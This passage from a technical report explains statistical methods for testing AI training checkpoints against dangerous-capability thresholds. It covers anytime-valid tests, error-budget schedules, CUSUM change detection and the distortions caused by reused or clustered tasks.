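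Tracking a confidence sequence for each group of tasks and then combining them gives a wider interval for the overall score than pooling the results. Hait considers this for tests made up of several equally weighted groups. In a simple symmetrical case with J groups, the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one, so with four groups of biology tasks it would be at least twice as wide. A developer that needs only the overall rate should pool the tasks and choose the weight of each group beforehand.

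### What repeated looks do to language-model rankings

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a simulation to measure the harm that unplanned looks can do. Six equally accurate models answered 2,000 simulated questions, and the researchers checked the ranking at 200 evenly spaced points. At each look, conventional methods tested every pair of models and corrected for the number of pairs, but not for the number of looks. At a nominal error rate of 5%, one standard test wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% of runs, and another did so in 51%. An anytime-valid method made an error in 1.6% of runs.

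The conventional tests were sound when used for a single planned look, with error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%. Exact ties are also the hardest case, like a model exactly at a threshold. When the models differed slightly, in steps of 0.4 percentage points, the conventional error rates over 200 looks fell to 4.6% and 11.7%, and the anytime-valid rate fell to 0.2%.

For each ordered pair of models, the anytime-valid method simulates a gambler who bets that the first model is better than the second. Each gambler's money is the average of five bets of different sizes. The method rules out a ranking of all the models once the gamblers who should lose under that ranking hold an average of 20 units each. It reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common.

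Khosravi and Huo also replayed results from 395 language models on six public benchmarks, using 50 random question orders and checking the results after every 1% of the questions. Halfway through MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the method had established half of the true differences among the 20 highest-scoring models. On ARC-Challenge it had established none by the halfway point and 82% by the end. As with planned looks, stopping early saved the most work in clear cases. Deciding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, but deciding this among only the top 20 took 31%.

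This guarantee requires the set of models to be fixed from the start, so it does not cover a new checkpoint, which counts as a new model. The replayed results also concern scores on fixed benchmarks. The guarantee there comes from asking the questions in random order, and no uncertainty about the score remains once a model has answered them all. A developer who wants to estimate how a model would answer similar questions from an attacker still faces sampling error after the last question.

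*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) addresses a problem closer to testing one checkpoint. It builds a confidence sequence for a single model's average score on a fixed set of questions. The method uses earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model will get right, then chooses the questions that should narrow the interval fastest. The interval narrows more slowly if the predictions are poor or the method concentrates too heavily on a few questions. On some of the paper's synthetic datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than the adaptive rules. Random choice is a sensible default for dangerous-capability tests, since a new checkpoint may differ from its predecessors in exactly the abilities being tested.

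In simulations, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found that anytime-valid methods can certify differences that do not exist if they treat questions as independent and interchangeable. This happened when the turns of one conversation affected each other, and when one model was better on some questions and worse on others, with almost no difference overall. Their method treats each group of related questions as one block. If evaluators cannot justify that grouping, it treats a complete run of the benchmark as a single observation. They warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache or some other source of randomness.

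In the 200-task example, the gambler should therefore place one bet on each group of translated or otherwise related problems. If the gambler instead bet on every problem as if it were new, a lucky group could multiply the gambler's money several times over.

### What optstop guarantees

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a free tool, optstop, that determines when to stop an evaluation while it is running. Pilditch (2026) describes the method in *Knowing When to Stop*. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that has a set probability (97% by default) of containing the AI's true performance, according to a Bayesian statistical model. An evaluator might set it to stop once the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. The tool applies this rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a group of tasks.

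The program can stop testing early when the interval reaches its target width, or when it has almost stopped narrowing, even if it is still wide. Otherwise, testing continues to the planned end. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the measured width by five before comparing it with the target, because stopping too soon could miss a rare success.

Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, generally with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. Every evaluation ran to the end while the tool recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The early score differed from the full score by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. None of the nine combinations had a success rate below 1%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, but Pilditch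 tested it separately.

Optstop does not guarantee any particular error rate. It aims for a narrow interval, but a narrow interval can still miss the true value. In a simulation with moderate variation between tasks, intervals that were supposed to contain the true value with 94% probability did so only about 80% of the time. If the misses fell equally on both sides, the top of the interval would be below the true value about 10% of the time. A developer that cleared models whenever the top was below 20% would then have a much higher error rate than the 2.5% in the earlier examples.

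Pilditch defends stopping on the Bayesian principle that conclusions depend on the data and the prior assumptions, not on the reason for stopping. Ramdas and colleagues accept this when the prior expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. They say problems arise quickly with the default priors that analysts often use for convenience, and are especially severe when the prior depends on the data. Optstop comes with default priors, and the one it uses for individual pass-or-fail tasks depends on the data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Pilditch distinguishes the promised width from long-run coverage and presents the tool mainly as a way to describe performance.

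A small suite may also have too few tasks to reach the target width of 5 points, which takes about 1,200 independent pass-or-fail tasks at a score near 20%. If the developer runs each of its 200 tasks once, optstop cannot reach that width, so it could stop early only under the rule that ends testing when intervals stop narrowing.

A developer could still use Optstop to save computing time, but make the safety decision with an e-process. The gambler would bet on the model's first attempt at each task, with the tasks in random order. The 2.5% guarantee would still hold if Optstop ended the test early, because it holds whatever the reason for stopping. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests using the tool first on completed evaluations, then in a "shadow mode" that reports possible savings without stopping anything, and only then live.

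### Monitoring vaccines for harm

For about two decades, health agencies have monitored continuously for harm. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organizations, checks medical records every week for selected illnesses after a new vaccine is introduced. Waiting several years to do a single analysis would leave people exposed to avoidable harm, but testing every week without correcting for the repeated tests would produce many false signals.

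Wald's original test requires the analyst to name a specific alternative, such as a doubling of the risk. If the vaccine raises the risk by 40%, a test designed for a doubling may conclude that there is no increase. To avoid this problem, Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, published in 2011, which compares the normal risk with whichever higher risk best fits the data so far.

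Suppose that c cases have occurred and that μ would be expected at the normal rate. If c is greater than μ, the logarithm of the maximized ratio is

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

Otherwise it is zero. With 12 cases where 5 would be expected, it is about 3.5, which means the data are about 33 times as probable at the best-fitting risk as at the normal risk.

The maximized test chooses the best-fitting risk after seeing the data, so Ville's inequality does not apply. Statisticians calculate its signal level for a maximum length of surveillance fixed in advance. If monitoring will end when the normal rate would have produced 10 cases, a level of about 3.47 keeps the overall chance of a false signal at 5%. If the risk had been chosen beforehand, a level of 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20, would be enough. The maximized test therefore allows looks at any time up to the planned end, but not an extension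 beyond it.

After a signal, researchers check the medical records, the expected rate and other possible explanations. In 2008, this kind of surveillance helped show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more fever-related seizures in young children than separate injections did. The US advisory committee on vaccines then withdrew its preference for the combined version.

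A developer could adopt the same two steps, using a continuous test to raise the first alarm and investigating carefully before halting anything. The maximized test suits one checkpoint with an unknown success rate and a firm limit on the number of tasks. As with any alarm rule, finishing without an alarm does not rule out a risk. For example, a vaccine that completes surveillance without a signal may still carry a risk too small to detect with the number of cases observed.

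### Choosing between planned looks and continuous monitoring

Planned looks are the better choice when the developer knows how many tasks it can run and will keep to that number. In the 200-task example, the betting test has about nine percentage points less power than the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and that loss isn't justified if the developer doesn't intend to use the freedom to stop at any time.

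An anytime-valid test is most useful when nobody can promise to stop on schedule. Staff may watch a live dashboard, outside testers may contribute new tasks in unpredictable numbers, or someone may request more testing after a doubtful result. The loss of power matters less here because testing can continue, and a model at 30% that has not set off the alarm after 200 tasks will almost certainly do so eventually.

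Wald's test works best when a developer has to choose between two well-separated rates and expects most models to be clearly on one side. For a model at 5%, it takes about 47 tasks on average, roughly half as many as planned looks with two boundaries take. A sensible limit on the number of tasks keeps the test from running too long on models in between.

Testing in stages can save tasks, but *Are We Testing Too Much?* points out that it can also make an evaluation take longer from start to finish. A developer with enough computers to run all 200 tasks at once saves no time by waiting for each result before starting the next. Continuous testing is more useful when each task is expensive, needs a human grader or occupies equipment that the developer cannot duplicate.

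The evaluator has to choose the test before seeing any results. If they planned five looks, missed the alarm by one success and then switched to an e-process to justify more tasks, there would be two chances of a false alarm. The guarantee covers only the checkpoint under test, however long testing continues.

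## Dividing the error budget across checkpoints while the model changes

To limit false alarms over a whole training run, a developer has to divide one error budget among all the checkpoints. Alpha spending divides a budget among looks at a single checkpoint, but its calculations depend on the correlations between looks and the information fraction at each look. There, the correlations are known because every look includes all the earlier results, and the fractions are known because the total number of tasks is planned.

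Neither fact holds across checkpoints. Checkpoint 9 is a different model from checkpoint 3, with its own true success rate, so the 200 results from checkpoint 3 are not data on checkpoint 9. The developer also may not know how many checkpoints there will be. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, call problems of this kind online multiple testing. Hypotheses arrive one at a time, and the analyst must decide each one without knowing what comes later.

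### What survives is the union bound

The union bound, the adding-up rule behind the Bonferroni correction, still applies to checkpoints. If the test of checkpoint k has false-alarm probability a_k, and the developer wants a total of at most a, it is enough that

a_1 + a_2 + … + a_K ≤ a.

Dividing the error budget across checkpoints works however the tests depend on each other, as *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes. The significance levels don't have to be equal.

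Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, apply the bound to a model in training. They freeze the model every few thousand epochs, run it on a fresh batch of tasks, and test whether its success rate is above a target. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the model has met their goal, not a reason for alarm, but their null hypothesis has the same form as an alarm rule's. Each checkpoint gets its own e-process, which starts at 1 and has to reach 1/a_k, where a_k is that checkpoint's share of the error budget. With 2.5% shared equally among twelve checkpoints, the threshold is 480, compared with 40 for a single test at 2.5%.

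With a total error budget of 2.5%, there is at least a 97.5% chance that every flagged checkpoint is above the target. The guarantee does not cover checkpoints that the test did not flag, even if they come after a flagged one.

Each checkpoint's share of the error budget has to cover every look at that checkpoint's data. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) shows why by simulating model updates that cause unwanted changes on exactly 2% of inputs, the most the developer will tolerate. Recomputing an ordinary 5% bound after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of these updates, compared with 3.3% for an anytime-valid test designed for the 2% limit.

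### Equal, growing and shrinking shares

Equal shares are the Bonferroni correction, with about 0.21% for each of twelve checkpoints. A developer who expects a crossing late in training can give later checkpoints more. One way is to make each share proportional to the compute the model will have used by then. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, which add up to 78, so the last checkpoint gets 12/78 of the budget. If the developer instead tests at every doubling of compute, each share is twice the one before. This is a special case, with g = 2, of a schedule that Russo and colleagues suggest for models that are expected to improve:

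a_k = a × (g − 1) × g^(k−1) / (g^K − 1).

All of these need a maximum number of tests. If the run might continue indefinitely, the developer can use an infinite series with a finite sum, such as

a_k = 6a / (π²k²),

which adds up to a because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Tian and Ramdas use this series in their experiments. The next table compares the four schedules for a total of 2.5%, with 200 tasks per checkpoint and the normal approximation.

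| Schedule | Share at first test | Share at twelfth test | Power at a true rate of 28%, first test | Power at 28%, twelfth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.21% | 0.21% | 49% | 49% |
| Proportional to compute | 0.03% | 0.38% | 30% | 56% |
| Doubling each time | 0.0006% | 1.25% | 8% | 70% |
| Unlimited series | 1.5% | 0.01% | 72% | 22% |

The unlimited series is badly suited to training. It gives three fifths of the budget to the first checkpoint, when the model is least capable. At the twelfth test, which is the last chance to catch a crossing, the model has to score above 30.5% to trigger the alarm. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials that keep adding new treatments, where later hypotheses get lower significance levels and so less power.

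Doubling the share at each checkpoint, by contrast, weakens the early tests. If a model jumps to 28% at the third checkpoint, the test there detects the jump only about 14% of the time, compared with 49% under equal shares. A later test will probably detect it, but someone could steal the model before then. Shares proportional to compute are a reasonable compromise for evenly spaced tests.

### Why an unlimited run cannot keep a constant level

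If every test has the same level, however small, the levels eventually add up to more than the budget. Requiring several significant results before stopping allows higher levels but doesn't remove this problem. If a wrong stop requires three false alarms, its probability is at most a third of the summed levels, so each level can be three times as high.

Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, prove that even requiring repeated significance before stopping does not allow a constant level for unbounded monitoring if the guarantee must hold for any dependence between looks. Suppose stopping at look k requires a fixed fraction of all looks so far to be significant. The number of significant looks required then grows in proportion to k, so a constant level would need shares of the error budget proportional to 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite,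 so these shares would eventually exceed any fixed budget.

Shares proportional to 1/k^v have a finite sum for any v above 1, so the developer can come as close to a constant level as it likes. But a v near 1 helps very little over twelve checkpoints. With v = 1.1 and no requirement for repeated significance, the first test gets about 0.24%, the twelfth gets about 0.015%, and nearly three quarters of the budget is reserved for tests after the twelfth.

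Bax and colleagues also describe geometric spending, in which each test gets a fixed fraction of the remaining budget. If the fraction is 10%, the first test gets 0.25% and the twelfth gets 0.08%. The twelfth test then has about 38% power at a true rate of 28%, compared with 22% under the 1/k² series.

Setting a generous maximum number of tests is usually better still. If the developer plans for 20 tests with equal shares of the error budget and runs only 12, the power at 28% is about 43% instead of 49%. Most developers can surely name a number of tests they will not exceed.

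### Recovering unused error

Statisticians have tried to improve on fixed schedules by moving error budget between tests. Tian and Ramdas describe an online fallback procedure in which a test that rejects its null hypothesis can pass its significance level to the next test. This helps most when the real effects come early. In a training run they tend to come late, and an alarm may stop the run before anyone can use the recovered budget. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, finds that such improvements over fixed schedules are usually minor.

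Fallback is far more useful under a clearance rule, where rejecting the null hypothesis means clearing a checkpoint. The developer can give the whole 2.5% to the first checkpoint and pass it to the next after each clearance, until a checkpoint fails. This agrees with the earlier argument that a clearance rule needs no correction if a failed clearance ends the run.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a version that can continue after a failed test. Their method trains a control policy in simulation, freezes it, and deploys it only if data from the current safe policy show that the new policy's expected cost is within a limit. The method divides the error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and reserves part of each share for further attempts if a policy is refused. When a test succeeds, its level is added to that of the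 next test, so the level approaches the full budget after a long series of successes.

For an alarm rule, Tian and Ramdas's ADDIS-Spending is more promising. It uses none of the error budget on tests with high p-values, which give little reason to doubt the null hypothesis. Early checkpoints produce many such results. With a p-value cut-off of 0.5, testing a model at 14% would use no budget about 99% of the time, because the model would score below 20% that often. This would leave more of the budget for the end of the run, without requiring the developer to predict when the model will cross the threshold. The method requires p-values that are independent, or dependent only between tests close together in time, so it is unsuitable if every checkpoint answers the same questions.

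Informally returning used error to the budget is unsafe, because a developer that ran a test, saw no alarm and returned its 0.21% could repeat this forever. *SGM* (2025) describes a system that modifies its own code and tests each modification before adopting it. The paper recommends fixing the maximum number of tests and the schedule beforehand, counting every test that has started, and not returning the error used on a test that failed.

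### Change detection with a CUSUM

Testing each checkpoint separately does not use the results from earlier ones. Consecutive scores of 23%, 24% and 24.5% look suspicious together, although none is above the uncorrected bound of 25.5%. Engineers who monitor factories have long handled this situation with change detection, which analyzes the results as one sequence to look for the point when the underlying process shifted.

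The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses it to detect when a language model becomes confident in its reasoning, gives the simple form

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + Z_k).

Z_k is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the latest result fits a changed process than an unchanged one. The alarm sounds when S_k reaches a chosen level h. A lower h detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms.

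In the 200-task example, the developer could compare a model at the 20% threshold with one that scores one standard error higher, at 22.8%. Under a normal approximation, Z_k is then the number of standard errors by which the score exceeds 20%, minus 0.5. The three scores above contribute 0.56, 0.91 and 1.09, so a CUSUM that started at zero would reach 2.56. Low scores reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long period of weak results early in training cannot offset a later rise.

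Change detection also measures error by the average run length, which is the expected number of looks before an alarm if no change ever happens. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. Independent tests at 2.5% each have an average run length of 40 looks, but about half of such runs would have a false alarm by the 28th look. More importantly, a finite average run length permits a false alarm in every sufficiently long run. A developer that wants at most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run has to set h to meet that limit over a fixed number of checkpoints.

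Detection delay is the number of looks between the change and the alarm. If the distributions before and after the change are known, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay among methods with the same average run length. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, attribute this result to earlier work and extend change detection to cases where neither distribution is known. Their method starts a new gambler at every look and combines all the gamblers' money. Raising the alarm when the combined money reaches 1/a units guarantees an average run length of at least 1/a looks.

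The guarantee can be very conservative. In the checkpoint example, a threshold of 40 becomes h = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, since the CUSUM works with logarithms. The actual average run length at that threshold is about 240 looks, and h ≈ 2 is enough for an average of 40 looks.

Shin and colleagues' extension matters for model training because a model below the threshold doesn't have one stable success rate. They demonstrate it on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assume only that the team's average winning margin before the change is at most −1, and they look for a rise above +1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method detects an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. A developer could likewise define the period before the change as any success rate up to 20%.

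A fixed threshold also avoids a common failure because it doesn't require a baseline period of stable performance. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used CUSUMs, among other methods, to look for declining performance in long conversations. In one replay of existing data, the best configuration detected a change only 6.7% of the time, because the decline began at the first turn and left no normal period to compare with. A developer that used the first few checkpoints as its baseline would have a similar problem, since the model is improving from the start.

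### A model that gains one point per checkpoint

Suppose a model's true success rate is 14% at the first checkpoint and rises by one point each time, reaching 20% at the seventh and 25% at the twelfth. The model first crosses the threshold at checkpoint 8, so any alarm before then is false. Each test uses 200 new tasks.

The example includes two CUSUMs, with alarm levels of 2 and 4. At level 2, the average run length is just under 40 looks, close to that of uncorrected tests. At level 4, a model that stayed at exactly 20% for all twelve checkpoints would have slightly less than a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, which makes this CUSUM comparable with Bonferroni. The table gives the first alarm in the run, calculated from the normal curve.

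| Rule | First alarm is false | First alarm is correct | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected tests | 3.7% | 71% | 26% |
| CUSUM, level 2 | 1.7% | 82% | 16% |
| Bonferroni | 0.3% | 28% | 72% |
| Shares proportional to compute | 0.3% | 36% | 64% |
| Doubling shares | less than 0.1% | 48% | 52% |
| Unlimited series | less than 0.1% | 6% | 93% |
| CUSUM, level 4 | less than 0.1% | 44% | 56% |

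Uncorrected tests produce few false alarms here because the model is at the 20% threshold for only one checkpoint and below it before that. The Bonferroni correction protects against the worst case, a model that stays at the threshold throughout, but it misses this model in nearly three runs out of four. The unlimited series misses it almost every time.

Each CUSUM does better than the equal-level tests with a similar error limit, because the evidence builds up over several checkpoints. Doubling shares detect this model slightly more often than the CUSUM with level 4, because the model crosses the threshold late in the run, when most of their error budget remains. The CUSUM's advantage over Bonferroni is clearest for a model that stays slightly above the threshold. If the true rate stays at 25%, Bonferroni takes about 6.4 tests on average to raise an alarm, while a CUSUM with level 4 that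 starts from zero takes a little under four.

Bonferroni does better than a CUSUM when the model improves suddenly. If the CUSUM is at zero when the model's true score jumps to 28% at the final checkpoint, the model has to score about 32.7% on that test to reach the alarm level of 4, which happens only 7% of the time. Bonferroni detects the same jump 49% of the time. A developer that cannot rule out such a jump should not rely on a CUSUM alone. It could give half the error budget to a CUSUM and half to separate tests, and by the union bound the overall chance of a false alarm would stay within the budget.

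A CUSUM alarm is evidence that the model was above the threshold at one or more checkpoints since the sum was last at zero. The latest checkpoint may not be one of them.

### Pooling neighboring checkpoints

The same difficulty affects any method that combines checkpoints. An earlier version of Russo and colleagues' method pooled evidence from all of training to test the hypothesis that every checkpoint was at or below the target. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that at least one checkpoint is above the target, but not which one. To draw a conclusion about a later checkpoint, they had to assume that performance would not fall or that success would persist. Their newer method tests each checkpoint separately and needs neither assumption.

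According to *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026), pooling independent streams of data can speed up a joint conclusion. If l streams contain a real effect of the same size, the combined evidence grows l times as fast as the evidence from one stream. But for a conclusion about one particular stream, pooling cannot give more power by a given deadline than the best test of that stream alone. Pooled data from other checkpoints can support a claim about the current checkpoint only with an extra assumption that links the checkpoints.

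It is natural to assume that capability never falls during training. The latest checkpoint is then at least as capable as the average of the last three, so evidence that the average is above 20% is also evidence that the latest is. In the rising example, the last three checkpoints have true rates of 23%, 24% and 25%. A test at the 2.5% level on all 600 results detects that their average is above the threshold about 68% of the time. The same test on only the last checkpoint's 200 results detects that its rate is above the threshold 43% of the time.

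The assumption does not help in the same way with clearance. The average can be below the threshold even when the latest checkpoint is above it. Clearing the latest checkpoint would also clear all the earlier ones, but by then the developer has little use for clearing them.

Capability scores can fall between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found fluctuations of 1.7 points between late checkpoints, and safety training can lower a score because the model starts refusing. Suppose two checkpoints are at 26% and post-training brings the third down to 18%. The pooled test would put the latest checkpoint above the threshold about 53% of the time, while a separate test of that checkpoint would do so only 0.3% of the time.

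This mistake may be tolerable if the developer is guarding against theft, because the two earlier checkpoints are dangerous and still exist. It matters more when the developer is deciding whether to release the third checkpoint. Even then, a lower score caused by refusals does not show that the model has lost the ability, so the developer should test a helpful-only version before treating the alarm as false. A developer that pools results should state the assumption in advance and retest the current checkpoint separately after any pooled alarm.

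### Testing the change from one version to the next

Several methods published in 2026 test the difference between two versions of a model, rather than each version against a fixed limit. They are mostly meant for companies that want to know whether an update has made their product worse. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities instead wants to know whether a new checkpoint is much better at them.

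In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses the fact that two models with the same answer to a question must get the same mark for it. If they disagree on 1% of questions, their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, then pay for grading only where the models differ. Balachandran combined this with an anytime-valid confidence sequence and tested it on 785 pairs of models. Of the harmless updates, 56% needed no grading. Updates that did need grading typically required 327 graded answers, compared with 2,906 when graders marked a random sample of all answers. The method can cover an unlimited sequence of updates with one error budget.

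This method could help confirm that a later snapshot is still close to one that evaluators tested thoroughly, a problem the Frontier Model Forum describes. However, it applies to tasks where the final answer determines the mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It does not cover open-ended responses that a judge has to assess, and many tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking use such responses.

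*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a method that uses a language model as a judge, together with a smaller number of human labels, to decide whether an update improved accuracy by more than a tolerance, worsened it by more than that, or did neither. The method runs four one-sided betting tests, each of which must reach 2/a units, or 80 units when a is 2.5%. Doubling the usual threshold of 1/a is enough because, whatever the true change in accuracy, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses. The judge's predictions help to choose which questions humans should label, but its errors do not affect the guarantee. The method covers one update, so a developer that used it after every checkpoint would still have to divide its error budget.

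*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that changes that are tolerable one at a time can add up to a large one. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can therefore miss a large change, however the error budget is divided. The model in the rising example gains only one point at each checkpoint, so a developer that allowed gains of up to two points could correctly approve all eleven steps and end up with a model at 25%. The paper suggests comparing every version with a fixed reference or keeping a cumulative allowance. For dangerous capabilities, the obvious fixed reference is the capability threshold. Developers can then best use comparisons between versions to decide when a checkpoint needs a full test.

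### Testing more often as training grows

If a crossing is most likely late in the run, the developer can also test more often then. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, objects to testing at steady or lengthening intervals. He proposes shrinking the intervals exponentially once training has used 10^22 operations, far fewer than frontier models now use, and stopping training automatically if abilities jump or seem likely to go far beyond the existing frontier. He recognizes the multiple-comparisons problem and suggests using a randomization test with a preset significance level to check whether an apparent jump is real.

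The theoretical model by Bova and colleagues shows why late testing matters. It ranks dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives each level a test sensitivity, which is the rate at which the tests detect dangers of that level. The chance of missing a crossing altogether is

exp(−R),

where R is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the highest level the model reaches. With a threshold at 5 and constant sensitivity, the weaker of two test programs misses just under 10% of crossings. The stronger program, which is four times as sensitive, has an average lag of 0.5 time steps before detection, compared with 1.5 for the weaker one.

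Bova and colleagues then suppose that sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for more serious dangers. The weaker program now misses 40% of crossings and the stronger one about 10%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, both miss more than 80%. An error budget that shrinks with every test causes a similar loss of sensitivity, even when the tests are as good as before. But because the model assumes no false alarms, it cannot be used to work out how much extra testing is justified once false alarms are counted.

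For a rough estimate, suppose the developer in the 200-task example divides the error budget equally and doubles the number of tests from 12 to 24, so each has a level of about 0.10%. The power of one test at a true rate of 28% falls from 49% to 41%. But the developer now runs two tests in the time it previously ran one, and if each uses new tasks, the probability that at least one detects the model is about 65%.

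The gain disappears if the developer splits the same tasks between the two tests. With 100 tasks in each, the probability of detecting the model in at least one test is only about 31%. Testing more often therefore requires more tasks, or a method such as a CUSUM that carries evidence from one test to the next.

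## How reused questions, changed test settings and retests distort the error rates

New tasks are expensive to write, so a developer often tries to get more results from the tasks it has. It may give the model several attempts at each task or use the same suite for every checkpoint. It may also improve its prompts, replace its grader, or repeat a test that seems to have gone wrong. These practices are ordinary, and some improve the evaluation, but each breaks an assumption behind the error rates in the 200-task example.

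### Five attempts at 40 tasks

Suppose the developer has only 40 tasks and runs each five times. The 200 results are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The within-task correlation is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. If it is 0, repeated attempts are as informative as new tasks, and if it is 1, the model always gets the same result on a given task, so repeating the task adds no information.

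Survey statisticians convert this correlation into a design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of the average. With m attempts per task and correlation ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five attempts per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is three times what it would be if the attempts were independent. The 200 results therefore carry as much information as about 67 independent attempts, and the standard error at the threshold is 4.9 points instead of 2.8. If the developer overlooks this and keeps the alarm bound at 25.5%, a model at the threshold sets off a false alarm about 13% of the time. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%. The chance of a wrong clearance is also about 13% per test. Moving the alarm bound to 29.6% brings the false alarm rate back to 2.5% per test but cuts the power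 at a true rate of 28% from 78% to about 39%.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests research across several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which solved 6.6% of the questions, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which solved 44.2%. Five attempts at 40 tasks would be equivalent to about 90 independent results for GPT-4o and 57 for GPT-5. A developer that estimated the correlation only once, early in training, could therefore set its alarm bound too low for later checkpoints.

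More attempts at the same tasks help very little. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, even unlimited attempts at 40 tasks give only as much information as 80 independent results. Mustahsan and colleagues report that, when tasks differ widely in difficulty, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten, though both use 400 attempts.

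The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each task and calculate the standard error from the 40 averages. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using task averages, but one of their formulas divides by the total number of attempts, as if they were independent. The same problem arises when questions share material. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

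Even the corrected standard error tends to be slightly too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a cultural values benchmark, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, slightly more than the 40 tasks in this example. It puts the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. Using Student's t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error, raises the alarm bound for 40 tasks from 1.96 to 2.02 standard errors. NIST suggests mixed models, which estimate the variation between tasks and between attempts separately. These models often give more precise results but require more assumptions about the data.

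Clustering also weakens the evidence from 200 straight failures. If they are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1.8% to about 4% under the beta-binomial distribution, which Kaur recommends for clustered results. Kaur also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from this count what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

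When an expert red-teamer sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would require starting again, either with another expert or without any memory of the first.

### The same tasks at every checkpoint

Now suppose the developer has 200 tasks, runs each once, and gives the same 200 to all twelve checkpoints. Each test is sound on its own, but the choice of tasks adds the same error to every score. If the within-task correlation is 0.5 and the tasks keep the same relative difficulty during training, any two checkpoints share half of their error variance. The choice of tasks and chance variation in the answers then each contribute a standard error of 2 points.

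For a model that stays at the threshold, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve tests from 26% to about 16%. The average number of false alarms is still 0.3 per run, so runs that have any now average nearly two. After a false alarm at one checkpoint, the chance of another at the next is about 18% instead of 2.5%, which makes the second look like confirmation of the first.

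False alarms are most likely in runs whose suite happens to be too easy for the model. About one suite in 44 would be at least four points too easy. With a suite exactly four points too easy, a model at the threshold has a 22% chance of setting off a false alarm at each test, and about a 95% chance of setting off at least one in twelve tests.

A suite that is too hard causes repeated misses in the same way. If a model stays at 28% for three checkpoints, the chance that all three tests miss it is about 1% if the tests are independent and about 6% if they use the same tasks.

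The Bonferroni correction remains valid, but a CUSUM does not, because it adds the shared error again at every look. For a model at the threshold, the sum should tend to fall by 0.5 per look, but it tends to rise by about 0.2 per look if the suite is two points too easy, as about one in six would be.

The scores don't reveal this problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that a graph of scores during training shows only the variation in the model's answers, because every point comes from the same questions. A smooth curve may therefore be several points too high throughout. Heineman and colleagues' method of estimating noise from a run's last checkpoints has the same limitation. They consider 20 checkpoints adequate, but using more would not show how much the score would change with different questions.

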